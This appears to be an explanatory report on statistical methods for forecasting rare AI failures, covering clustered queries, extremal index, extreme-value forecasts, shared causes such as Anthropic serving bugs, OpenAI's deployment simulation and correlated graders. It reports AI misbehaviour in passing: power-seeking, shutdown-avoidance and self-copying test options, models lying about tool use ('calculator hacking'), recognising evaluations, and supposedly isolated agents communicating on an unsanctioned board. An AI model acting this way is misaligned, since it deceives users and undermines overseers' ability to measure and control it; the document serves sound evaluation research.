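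If the deployment instead uses exactly the 100 tested templates, in equal shares, the differences between templates affect the test and the deployment in the same way and cancel out. The margin is then about 0.85 million failures, slightly less than under independence, even though failures are as clustered as before. Applying the design effect here would make the interval 2.5 times too wide.

All these margins also assume that applications vary independently. A change that affects every application at once can add a much larger error.

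### The expected count

Clustering doesn't change the forecast of 2 million, because Np depends only on the average rate. Broadwater (2026) makes this kind of projection in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, multiplying the number of queries by the estimated failure rate, and describes the formula as a first-order approximation that assumes independent responses. Only the error bars around the result need that assumption, and Broadwater acknowledges that correlation could make them too optimistic.

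The study took 90 prompts from AIR-BENCH 2024, a safety benchmark, five from each of 18 risk categories. Four models answered each prompt 100 times at a temperature of zero, the least random setting, and again at higher temperatures with fewer repeats. Another model judged the responses, counting a response as a failure if it was harmful, incoherent or did not explicitly refuse a harmful request.

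At a temperature of zero, Gemma 3N E4B failed in 19.5% of responses and GPT-OSS 20B in 7.8%. Broadwater projects these rates to 19,504 and 7,821 failures per 100,000 queries. The comparison depends heavily on what counts as a failure:

| Definition of failure | Gemma, per 100,000 | GPT-OSS, per 100,000 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses only | 5,361 | 1,262 | 4.2 |
| Also responses without an explicit refusal | 19,504 | 1,715 | 11.4 |
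| Also incoherent responses | 19,504 | 7,821 | 2.5 |

The projections come without intervals. If Gemma's 9,000 responses were independent, the 95% margin would be about 800 failures per 100,000 queries. If each prompt either always failed or never did, the 9,000 responses would give only as much information as 90 independent ones, and the margin would be about 8,200. For new prompts of the same kind, the true margin is probably between these figures and closer to the second, because responses at a temperature of zero vary little. For a separate comparison of temperatures, Broadwater resampled whole prompts, which accounts for this clustering.

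Another result in the study suggests that the failure rate depends heavily on the choice of prompts. In a calibration run on different prompts, the same Gemma model failed about 5.5% of the time at the same temperature. That rate projects to about 5,500 failures per 100,000 queries, less than a third of the later figure. Broadwater also found that estimates stabilized after 20 to 50 responses per prompt. Those estimates apply only to the prompts tested, and the failure rate on another set can be very different.

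Broadwater contrasts these failure rates with scores from only three responses per prompt, where Gemma scored 0.978 out of 1 and GPT-OSS 0.989. But sampling more responses to the same prompts at the same temperature only reduces the noise in an average; it doesn't change the expected value. Under the study's scoring rule, Gemma's 100-response results imply a score of about 0.876. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap this large, so the two sets of results probably differ in how responses were scored.

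Both projections apply only to traffic that resembles the 90 prompts. Almost none of a general chatbot's queries are AIR-BENCH requests, and Broadwater cautions that the failure rates depend on the prompts and settings tested.

### The chance of any failure

For some behaviours, a developer cares less about the total number of failures than about whether any occur. At a given failure rate, clustering makes a deployment less likely to contain any failures.

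Let g be the average number of failures in a group that has at least one. The expected number of failures is the expected number of groups multiplied by g, so the expected number of groups is Np/g. If groups are rare and arise independently, their number approximately follows a Poisson distribution, the usual distribution for counts of rare independent events. The chance of at least one failure is then

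1 − exp(−Np/g)

With one expected failure and no grouping, this is 63%. If failures come in groups averaging 20, it is about 5%.

| Expected failures | Chance of any, ungrouped | Chance of any, groups averaging 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 63% | 4.9% |
| 3 | 95% | 14% |
| 20 | almost 100% | 63% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 99.3% |

For the same expected number of failures, fewer incidents mean more failures in each. If one failure is expected and failures come in groups that average 20, a deployment with any failures has about 20.5 of them on average.

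Probability theorists call these groups clumps. In *The Heuristic*, the opening chapter of a book on the Poisson clumping heuristic, Aldous (1989) gives a general language for such approximations, which he calls "more than slightly vague". *Approximating dependent rare events* (2013) gives the conditions more precisely. If the number of clumps is approximately Poisson and the clumps are roughly independent with similarly distributed sizes, the total number of events approximately follows a compound Poisson distribution. The paper uses earthquakes as its example, because a large one often sets off several more.

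The paper also applies the formula to runs of heads in coin tossing, where it is easy to check. With a fair coin and 1,000 starting positions, the expected number of positions that begin ten heads in a row is 1,000/1,024, or 0.98. A run of 12 heads adds three to this count, and runs of at least ten heads add two on average. The chance of at least one such run is therefore about 1 − exp(−0.49), or 39%. Treating the positions as independent would give 62%.

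Grouping changes the timing of very rare failures. Suppose a language model fails in a particular way once in a billion responses, on a service with 2.5 billion queries a day. That gives an average of 2.5 failures a day. The chance of at least one on a given day is 92% if failures are independent, but 12% if they come in groups averaging 20. Over 30 days, the chance with grouping rises to 98%. With grouping, a first week without failures is quite likely, though it would be surprising if failures were independent.

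The formula uses the average group size, which can differ from the design effect. If every group has exactly 20 failures, both are about 20. But suppose 99% of groups have one failure and 1% have 1,901. The average is still 20 and the chance of any failure is still 4.9%, but the design effect is about 1,800 because variance depends on the squares of the group sizes. Using the design effect in the formula would incorrectly give a chance of about 0.06%. A developer would also see very different incidents in the two cases, since most incidents in the second involve a single failure.

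For a given failure rate p, clustering lowers the chance that a deployment has any failures. But a developer usually has to estimate p from a test, and clustering also makes that estimate less certain, which can offset the reduction. Suppose a test of 30,000 queries finds no failures and the deployment will have 10,000 queries. If failures are independent, the 95% upper bound on p is 1 in 10,000. At that bound, the deployment has one expected failure and a 63% chance of at least one. If failures come in groups averaging 20 in both the test and the deployment, the upper bound on p is 20 times as high. The deployment then has 20 expected failures at the bound, but the expected number of groups is still one, so the chance of at least one failure is still 63%.

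Grouping therefore has no effect on this bound when group sizes are the same in the test and the deployment. With grouping, however, the number of failures that the clean test cannot rule out rises from one to 20. If the 30,000 test queries came from unrelated sources and only the deployment had groups, the chance of any failure would be at most about 5%.

### The extremal index

The same arithmetic applies to the highest value in a sequence, such as the most dangerous query a deployment will receive. Give each query a risk score and choose a threshold so high that only τ of the n queries are expected to exceed it. If scores are independent, the chance that none does is close to exp(−τ). Leadbetter, in *Extremes and Local Dependence in Stationary Sequences*, studied sequences whose neighbouring values may depend on one another, provided that values far apart are nearly independent at high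 levels. The chance that none exceeds the threshold then typically approaches

exp(−θτ)

Leadbetter called θ the extremal index. It lies between 0 and 1 and is usually the inverse of the average number of high values in a cluster, so clusters that average 20 high values give θ = 0.05. The maximum of n clustered values behaves like the maximum of θn independent ones. With θ = 0.05, the highest score in a deployment of 100,000 clustered queries would behave like the highest score among 5,000 independent queries.

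In one of Leadbetter's examples, due to L. de Haan, each value is the larger of a new random draw and a fixed fraction of the previous value. One very high draw keeps the following values high for some time, so θ is 0.05 when the fraction is 0.95 and the draws have a suitable distribution.

An evaluator can't work out θ from the ρ of common failures, because ordinary correlation does not determine θ. Leadbetter notes that for normally distributed sequences, θ is 1 as long as correlations fade quickly enough with distance. Neighbouring values in such a sequence can be strongly correlated, but if the sequence is long enough, its extremes occur almost as if they were independent.

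The extremal index θ is also not always the inverse of the average cluster size. Buriticá, Meyer and colleagues (2021) use that interpretation in *Some variations on the extremal index*, but Smith (1988), in *A counterexample concerning the extremal index*, constructed a sequence for which it fails. Abadi, Freitas and Freitas (2018), in *Dynamical counterexamples regarding the Extremal Index*, describe θ and the inverse of the average cluster size as usually equal and discuss further exceptions.

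To apply the theory to a deployment, an evaluator can order queries by template or application, since the order doesn't affect the maximum. The approximation then requires many clusters, each small compared with the total number of queries. It would be unreliable for a service where a few applications send most of the traffic.

### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

Jones and colleagues use extreme value theory to forecast failures that are too rare to appear in a test of limited size. They measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A query with an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000 will nearly always pass if the test samples only one response, but its probability still gives information about riskier queries that the test missed.

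Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability q into a score, −ln(−ln q), which rises with q. For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly in a straight line at the high end, as it does in the tail of a Gumbel distribution, one of the three standard distributions for maxima. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the number of queries expected in deployment.

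The line means that −ln q for the riskiest query shrinks by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in queries. If the top 1 in 100 queries has an elicitation probability q of 1 in 1,000,000, and the top 1 in 1,000 has a probability of 1 in 10,000, then −ln q has fallen from 13.8 to 9.2, two thirds of its earlier value. Continuing the line gives 6.1 for the top 1 in 10,000 and 4.1 for the top 1 in 100,000, which correspond to elicitation probabilities of about 0.2% and 1.7%.

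They forecast three quantities:

- the highest elicitation probability among the deployment queries
- the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold
- the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each query once

For the misuse tests, Jones and colleagues chose ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological topics. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without safety training wrote 100,000 queries for each, all from one set of instructions. Because generating full responses takes a lot of compute, most tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence or of a key word within it, which a model can calculate in a single pass. The forecasts used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest probability in deployments of 10,000 to 90,000 queries. They were tested on two Claude models and their base versions.

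They also tested for misaligned actions by generating about 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then answered multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, avoid shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. The elicitation probability was the chance that the model chose that option.

The table compares the method with a simpler one that fits a normal distribution to all the scores. An error of 1 means a forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

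| Forecast | Average log error, ten highest scores | Average log error, normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse: highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Misuse: share of queries above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Misuse: chance of at least one target sentence | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned actions: highest elicitation probability | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned actions: share of system prompts above 50% | 1.05 | 4.10 |

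An average log error of 1.7 corresponds to a factor of about 50. Since 72% of the forecasts of the highest misuse probability were within a factor of ten, some of the others must have been wrong by several orders of magnitude. Most of the probabilities were tiny, and the average absolute error was below 0.02. For forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten. The method underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the normal distribution, which is an advantage when underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates.

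In a smaller experiment closer to real use, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 10,000 queries at least 100 times each, and a response counted as useful to an attacker if it contained the key word. Forecasts of the highest probability had an average log error of 0.17, or a factor of about 1.5. When the highest probability was below 50% in the test sample but above 50% in deployment, the forecast also exceeded 50% three times out of four.

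Jones and colleagues also used the forecasts to choose between two models for generating attacks on a fixed budget. They picked the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the more common winner. Accuracy rose to 79% when the options differed by more than a factor of 100.

The paper lists several limits of its forecasts. A fit to ten queries is sensitive to which queries happen to be in the test, and the test may be too small to reach the part of the distribution where the straight line holds. The forecasts have no uncertainty estimates. The largest deployments studied were about a thousand times the size of the test, far smaller than real services, and the paper does not study attackers who adapt or other changes in the mix of queries.

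### Clustering and the ten highest scores

The misuse queries were independent draws from one set of instructions, and Jones and colleagues did not test the method on clustered queries, such as those that share templates. The effects described here are inferences from the method and from extreme value theory.

Suppose a clustered test has 100 templates with ten near-copies of each and, as in the earlier example, the top 1 in 100 has an elicitation probability of one in a million. The ten highest scores would typically all come from one template, with elicitation probabilities close to one in a million. The fitted line would show almost no increase in risk with scale, so the forecast for 100,000 queries would stay near one in a million. If the deployment also had ten queries per template, it would contain 10,000 templates, and its riskiest query would have an elicitation probability of about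 0.2%, which is about 2,000 times the forecast.

The error can also go the other way. If nine of the ten highest scores come from one dangerous template and the tenth from a much safer one, the gap between the two templates may make the fit overstate how rapidly risk rises with scale. In either case, the ten points contain much less information than ten independent queries would.

The system prompts in the misaligned-action tests have a structure that could produce this problem. Jones and colleagues combined 21 fields, 15 tones, three levels of detail and three levels of reliance on examples, then generated 35 system prompts for each of the 2,835 combinations. A random sample of 1,000 prompts would cover many combinations. If an evaluator instead took all 35 prompts from each of 29 combinations, the sample would be about the same size, but the ten riskiest prompts could easily share a field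 and tone.

Clustering in the deployment makes the forecast too high instead. Suppose the test queries are independent, so the fitted line is right, but high-risk queries in the deployment come in clusters averaging 20 (θ = 0.05). The highest elicitation probability among 100,000 deployment queries would then be about what 5,000 independent queries would give. In the example, that is about 0.1%, while the forecast would be 1.7%.

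The forecast of at least one failure has a similar weakness, because Jones and colleagues simulate a deployment by drawing each query's elicitation probability independently. Once those probabilities are fixed, multiplying the queries' chances of not failing is valid as long as responses don't influence one another. But if high probabilities cluster in the same deployments, more deployments will contain none of them, and the chance of any failure will be lower than forecast.

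Equal clustering in the test and the deployment would not fully solve the problem. Leadbetter points out that clustering affects the second-highest value, the third-highest and so on in a more complicated way than it affects the maximum. The fit depends on all of the ten highest values, so an evaluator can't correct it just by multiplying the number of queries by the extremal index θ.

A more promising correction is to keep only the highest score from each template, fit the line to the ten highest of these, and extend it to the number of templates expected in deployment. *Approximating dependent rare events* calls the equivalent step for runs of heads "declumping". The evaluator would need roughly the same number of queries per template in the test and the deployment, because a template's highest score tends to rise with the number of queries drawn from it. For system prompts, the evaluator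 would count distinct applications. If each application uses one system prompt, a deployment with a billion queries from 10,000 applications has at most 10,000 different system prompts, so the line should extend no further than 10,000.

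## Causes shared by the whole deployment

The corrections for clustering described so far treat clusters as independent. A shared cause breaks that assumption because it changes failure rates in many clusters at once. Examples are a model update, a new system prompt, a server fault and a scoring model that incorrectly scores a certain kind of answer. Grouping queries by user, template or application doesn't capture such a cause, because it links queries that have none of these in common.

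### One week or several

Suppose a service's failure rate moves from week to week around a long-run average p, and the weekly rates have a standard deviation of σ. An evaluator spreads n otherwise independent queries evenly over T weeks. The variance of the estimate of p is then approximately

p(1 − p)/n + σ²/T

More queries reduce only the first term. With p = 1% and σ = 0.3 percentage points:

| Test | Error from sampling queries | Error from sampling weeks | Total standard error |
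|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 queries in one week | 0.10 points | 0.30 points | 0.32 points |
| 1,000,000 queries in one week | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1,000 queries over ten weeks | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| 10,000 queries over ten weeks | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.14 |

A thousand queries spread over ten weeks are almost as informative as a million from one week. The correlation between two queries from the same week is only about 0.0009 here, but it applies to every pair, so one week's queries can never give more information than about 1,100 independent ones.

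An evaluator also cannot estimate σ from a single week of data. Clustering by week would leave one cluster, whose residuals sum to zero, so the standard error would be 0. Several weeks allow a rough estimate. If weekly rates follow a normal distribution and the evaluator measures each one precisely, the 95% interval for σ runs from 0.69 to 1.8 times the estimate with ten weeks, and from 0.57 to 3.7 times with four. These intervals also assume that the weeks are independent. If one system prompt stays in place for all ten weeks, the data include only that prompt and cannot be used to estimate the effect of changing it.

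A forecast for one future week has a larger error than an estimate of the average across weeks, because that week also deviates from the average. With 10,000 queries from one week, the standard error rises from 0.32 to 0.44 points. But if the same conditions hold during the test and the deployment, their effect cancels out of the forecast error.

Failure rates may vary over time even when the developer changes nothing. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, gave GPT-4o the same physics task ten times every three hours for about three months, with the model version, settings and prompt fixed. Periodic changes, consistent with daily and weekly rhythms, accounted for about 20% of the variance in the results. If that figure refers to averages of ten responses and the rest of the variance comes from independent randomness in each response,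 two responses from the same round have a correlation of about 0.024. Any number of responses from one round would then give at most about as much information as 40 independent ones. One task and one older model are weak evidence for a general rule, but spreading test runs over different hours and days takes little extra effort.

### Prompt changes and serving faults

In spring 2026, users complained for weeks that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes:

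- From 4 March to 7 April, the default reasoning effort was medium instead of high, and most users kept the default.
- From 26 March to 10 April, a bug repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had once been idle for over an hour.
- From 16 to 20 April, a new line in the system prompt told the model to keep final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more.

Anthropic had tested the new line for several weeks and found no regression. After the complaints, engineers removed lines of the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for two models. The idle-session bug was harder to find because an unrelated display change suppressed it in most command-line sessions, including those the engineers were testing. None of the three changes affected customers who called the models directly through the API, so an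 evaluator who tested that way would not have detected these problems, however many queries they ran.

The changes affected different parts of the traffic on different schedules, and Anthropic found the early reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback. An evaluator could compare such reports with a record of how much the measured failure rate usually varies from week to week.

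A fault in the servers can combine a shared cause with clustering by user. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025), from Anthropic, describes three bugs that overlapped in August and September 2025. The first sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. Anthropic's public incident notice, *Model output quality* (2025), dates the resulting drop in quality from 5 August to 4 September. At first the bug affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August made it worse, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour of 31 August, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

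The routing was "sticky", so after one request went to the wrong server, the user's next ones were likely to go there too. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message. If each request had an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, a user's chance of at least one misrouted request would be 30% after about 45 requests and 98% after 500. A coding agent can make hundreds of requests in a few days of work, so independent misrouting would probably have affected many more users, with fewer bad responses for each. McAllister doesn't give the number of requests per user, and the 0.8% covers all uses of Sonnet 4, so these figures aren't enough to measure how strong the clustering was.

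Clustering by user would account for the sticky routing but not for the twentyfold rise in misrouted requests. Suppose the model fails on 1% of correctly routed requests and 5% of misrouted ones. The overall failure rate would be 1.03% when 0.8% of requests are misrouted and 1.64% when 16% are. A test in mid-August, even with one query from each of a million users, would have produced a narrow interval around 1.03%.

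The rise also depended on where customers bought access. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock platform but stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. A second bug corrupted the output of Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 over the same few days, so a comparison between those models could have missed it. Anthropic's benchmarks and safety evaluations did not detect the problems users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company responded by making its evaluations more sensitive and running them continuously on its production systems, which also provides data on variation over time.

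Separate runs can also influence one another. The evaluator METR (2026) found that roughly 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. Runs that exchange information are not independent trials, even if the evaluator started each one separately.

### OpenAI's deployment simulation

The most detailed published comparison of forecast and actual failure rates is a July 2026 OpenAI study by Williams and colleagues. It used about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026, with roughly 700,000 from GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

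The new model writes its own replies in a random sample of real conversations, and an automated audit searches those replies for new kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers then finalise the instructions for a set of graders (models that score responses), which measure how often each behaviour occurs. After release, the same graders score the new model's real responses. The graders were versions of GPT-5 Thinking and scored only the last response in each conversation.

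Forecasts of 20 behaviours for three models gave 60 pairs of predicted and actual rates, with a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This mostly means that the method can tell common behaviours from rare ones, because GPT-5.4's most common behaviour was almost 150 times as frequent as its least common. With rates that far apart, a correlation of 0.91 is compatible with typical errors of nearly a factor of two around the best-fitting line.

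A forecast that nothing will change is harder to beat. For GPT-5.4, the simulation gave the better forecast for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but was no better on average. It did better when a behaviour's rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, giving the better forecast in 8 of 11 cases. Across all the releases, it predicted the direction of such changes 84% of the time. The table shows four of the GPT-5.4 forecasts, in failures per 100,000 responses.

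| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Extremist content | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The largest forecast error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The actual rate was 21 times the forecast. Sampling error can't explain this gap, because 100,000 independent responses would contain about 35 cases at the actual rate, give or take 6, and fewer than two at the forecast rate.

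To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 respond to conversations from its own deployment. The model and the traffic were the same, so any difference between those results and its actual failure rates must come mainly from the simulated environment. The environment accounted for most of the largest errors. If it had been perfect, the largest remaining error would have been about a factor of 2.5. The researchers suspect that the main problem was that the simulation generated responses with different software from the live service, which they have since corrected. The software mismatch was a shared cause within the test because it affected all the simulated responses, so a larger simulation would have produced the same wrong estimate with a smaller standard error.

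Tools are harder to reproduce than other parts of the environment because their results depend on files and websites that change. In a separate experiment on coding tasks by OpenAI's employees, another model simulated the tools' replies, and a checker based on GPT-5.4 had to tell real work from simulated work. At first, the checker mistook the simulated version for the real one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to chance, after the simulating model got access to the original conversation, the matching code and examples of past replies.

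Responses in a conventional test may also share a cause, because the model can recognise that it is being tested. When asked whether conversations were evaluations, GPT-5.2 labelled at least 98.9% of those from every type of conventional test as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. If recognising a test makes a model more careful, its failure rate will be lower across the whole test, and adding more prompts of the same kind would not correct the estimate. The detection rates alone don't show that recognising a test makes models more careful.

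The study offers suggestive but imperfect evidence on variation over time. The typical behaviour's rate varied more within a deployment than between models, but the reverse was true above the 75th percentile, so the largest changes came with new models. The analysis excluded GPT-5.4, whose data covered only two weeks, and Williams and colleagues warn that adjustments made during a deployment confound the comparison.

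Chance must also account for some of the weekly variation in rare behaviours. If the conversations were spread evenly over each deployment, each week would contain about 15,000 to 50,000 of them. At 5 failures per 100,000, roughly the rate for self-harm, that is one to three failures a week, and a change from one to three would look like a tripling of the rate. Behaviours near 250 per 100,000 would produce dozens of failures a week, so large changes in their rates are more likely to be real.

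The error bars in the study's charts are binomial standard errors (labeled "Bernoulli" in the study), which cover only this kind of chance variation. For calculator hacking in 700,000 responses, the standard error is about 2.2 per 100,000, but the forecast missed by 33.5 per 100,000. The bars are a reasonable guide to how well a sample measures the traffic it came from, but they are far too narrow for forecast error. Past forecast errors are a better guide, although they come from only three model releases. OpenAI now uses the simulations in its safety reviews before release, so more forecast errors should become available.

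### The threshold for new behaviours

Williams and colleagues also predicted that GPT-5.4's traffic would contain no new kind of misalignment above a certain rate. They assumed that their audit would find any behaviour that occurred at least ten times in the sample. They allowed a 5% chance of missing any new behaviour and divided it among at most ten of them, or 0.5% each. The threshold is the rate at which a behaviour has a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times. For 700,000 independent samples, it is 2.86 per 100,000, or 20 expected occurrences. The audit found no new behaviour.

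**Hypothetical: occurrences in groups of five.** Suppose that the 20 expected occurrences came in groups of exactly five and that the groups arose independently. The sample would contain four groups on average, and the behaviour would reach ten occurrences only if there were at least two. The chance of none or one is

e⁻⁴ × (1 + 4) = 9.2%

instead of 0.5%. If ten new behaviours all occurred at the threshold rate, independently of one another, the chance of missing at least one would rise from 5% to 62%. Restoring the 0.5% would require a threshold of about 5.3 per 100,000.

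OpenAI's sampling method answers this objection well. The prediction was about the failure rate in the same two weeks the sample came from, so choosing turns at random justifies treating them as independent. Groups of five turns from one source should also be rare in such a sample. If it included one eligible turn in 500, a source would need about 2,500 occurrences in two weeks to contribute five on average. Hardly any user would produce that many, and taking one turn per user would prevent even those users from contributing a group. A widely used template or a server fault could still produce that many occurrences.

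The threshold is therefore sound for those two weeks, if the audit works as assumed. There is much less reason to trust it for other weeks. If a behaviour appears only while a certain fault is active, and the fault is active in one fortnight out of ten, there is a 90% chance that the log contains no examples, in which case a larger sample from it would not help.

The assumption that the audit can recognise a given behaviour matters more than the grouping. If there is a 5% chance that it can't, the chance of missing the behaviour at the threshold is about 5.5%, and no sample size can bring that below 5%. The evidence that the audit works is that it would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, which Williams and colleagues call limited because it is one fairly common behaviour.

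### Errors shared by graders

An audit or grader that makes a systematic mistake makes it throughout the evaluation. Let s be the share of real failures that a grader catches and f the share of acceptable responses that it wrongly flags. The measured failure rate is

sp + f(1 − p)

Suppose the true rate is 20 per 100,000, the grader catches 80% of failures, and it wrongly flags one acceptable response in 10,000. The measured rate is 16 + 10 = 26 per 100,000. With 700,000 responses, the 95% binomial interval runs from about 22 to 30 and excludes the true rate. More responses would only narrow the interval around 26.

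The OpenAI study applied the same graders to simulated and real responses. This suits a test of the forecast, because much of the graders' error then affects both failure rates equally. For the same reason, the correlation of 0.91 is not evidence that the graders count failures correctly. A change of grader can also look like a change in the model. Williams and colleagues had to recalculate GPT-5's scores on one set of evaluations because the graders had changed since the original results.

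Using several graders helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven model families judge whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so by the design effect formula their nine votes were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation would never raise this number above about 2.6.

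All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When all nine gave the same answer, it was right 90.9% of the time. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% predicted for independent judges. Across the datasets, better methods of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between actual and predicted accuracy, even when they could use the correct answers.

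Many of these sentence pairs were difficult because Kohli chose a third of them from the pairs people disagreed on most. But the panel was worth only 2.0 to 2.5 votes on the other tasks too, including one where it was right about 93% of the time. None of the tasks involved spotting rare harmful responses, so the exact correlation may differ for that task. Even so, an evaluator should not treat agreement between several graders as if each had checked the response independently.

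Human reviewers can remove a grader's false alarms much more easily than they can find the failures it misses. In the example above, the grader flags 182 of the 700,000 responses, and a person could read them all and remove the 70 or so false alarms. About 4 per 100,000 of the responses that the grader passes are missed failures, so a reviewer would have to read about 25,000 of those responses to find one. It takes much less work to find out how many failures the grader misses by running it on a model known to produce the harm, as Kaur recommends.
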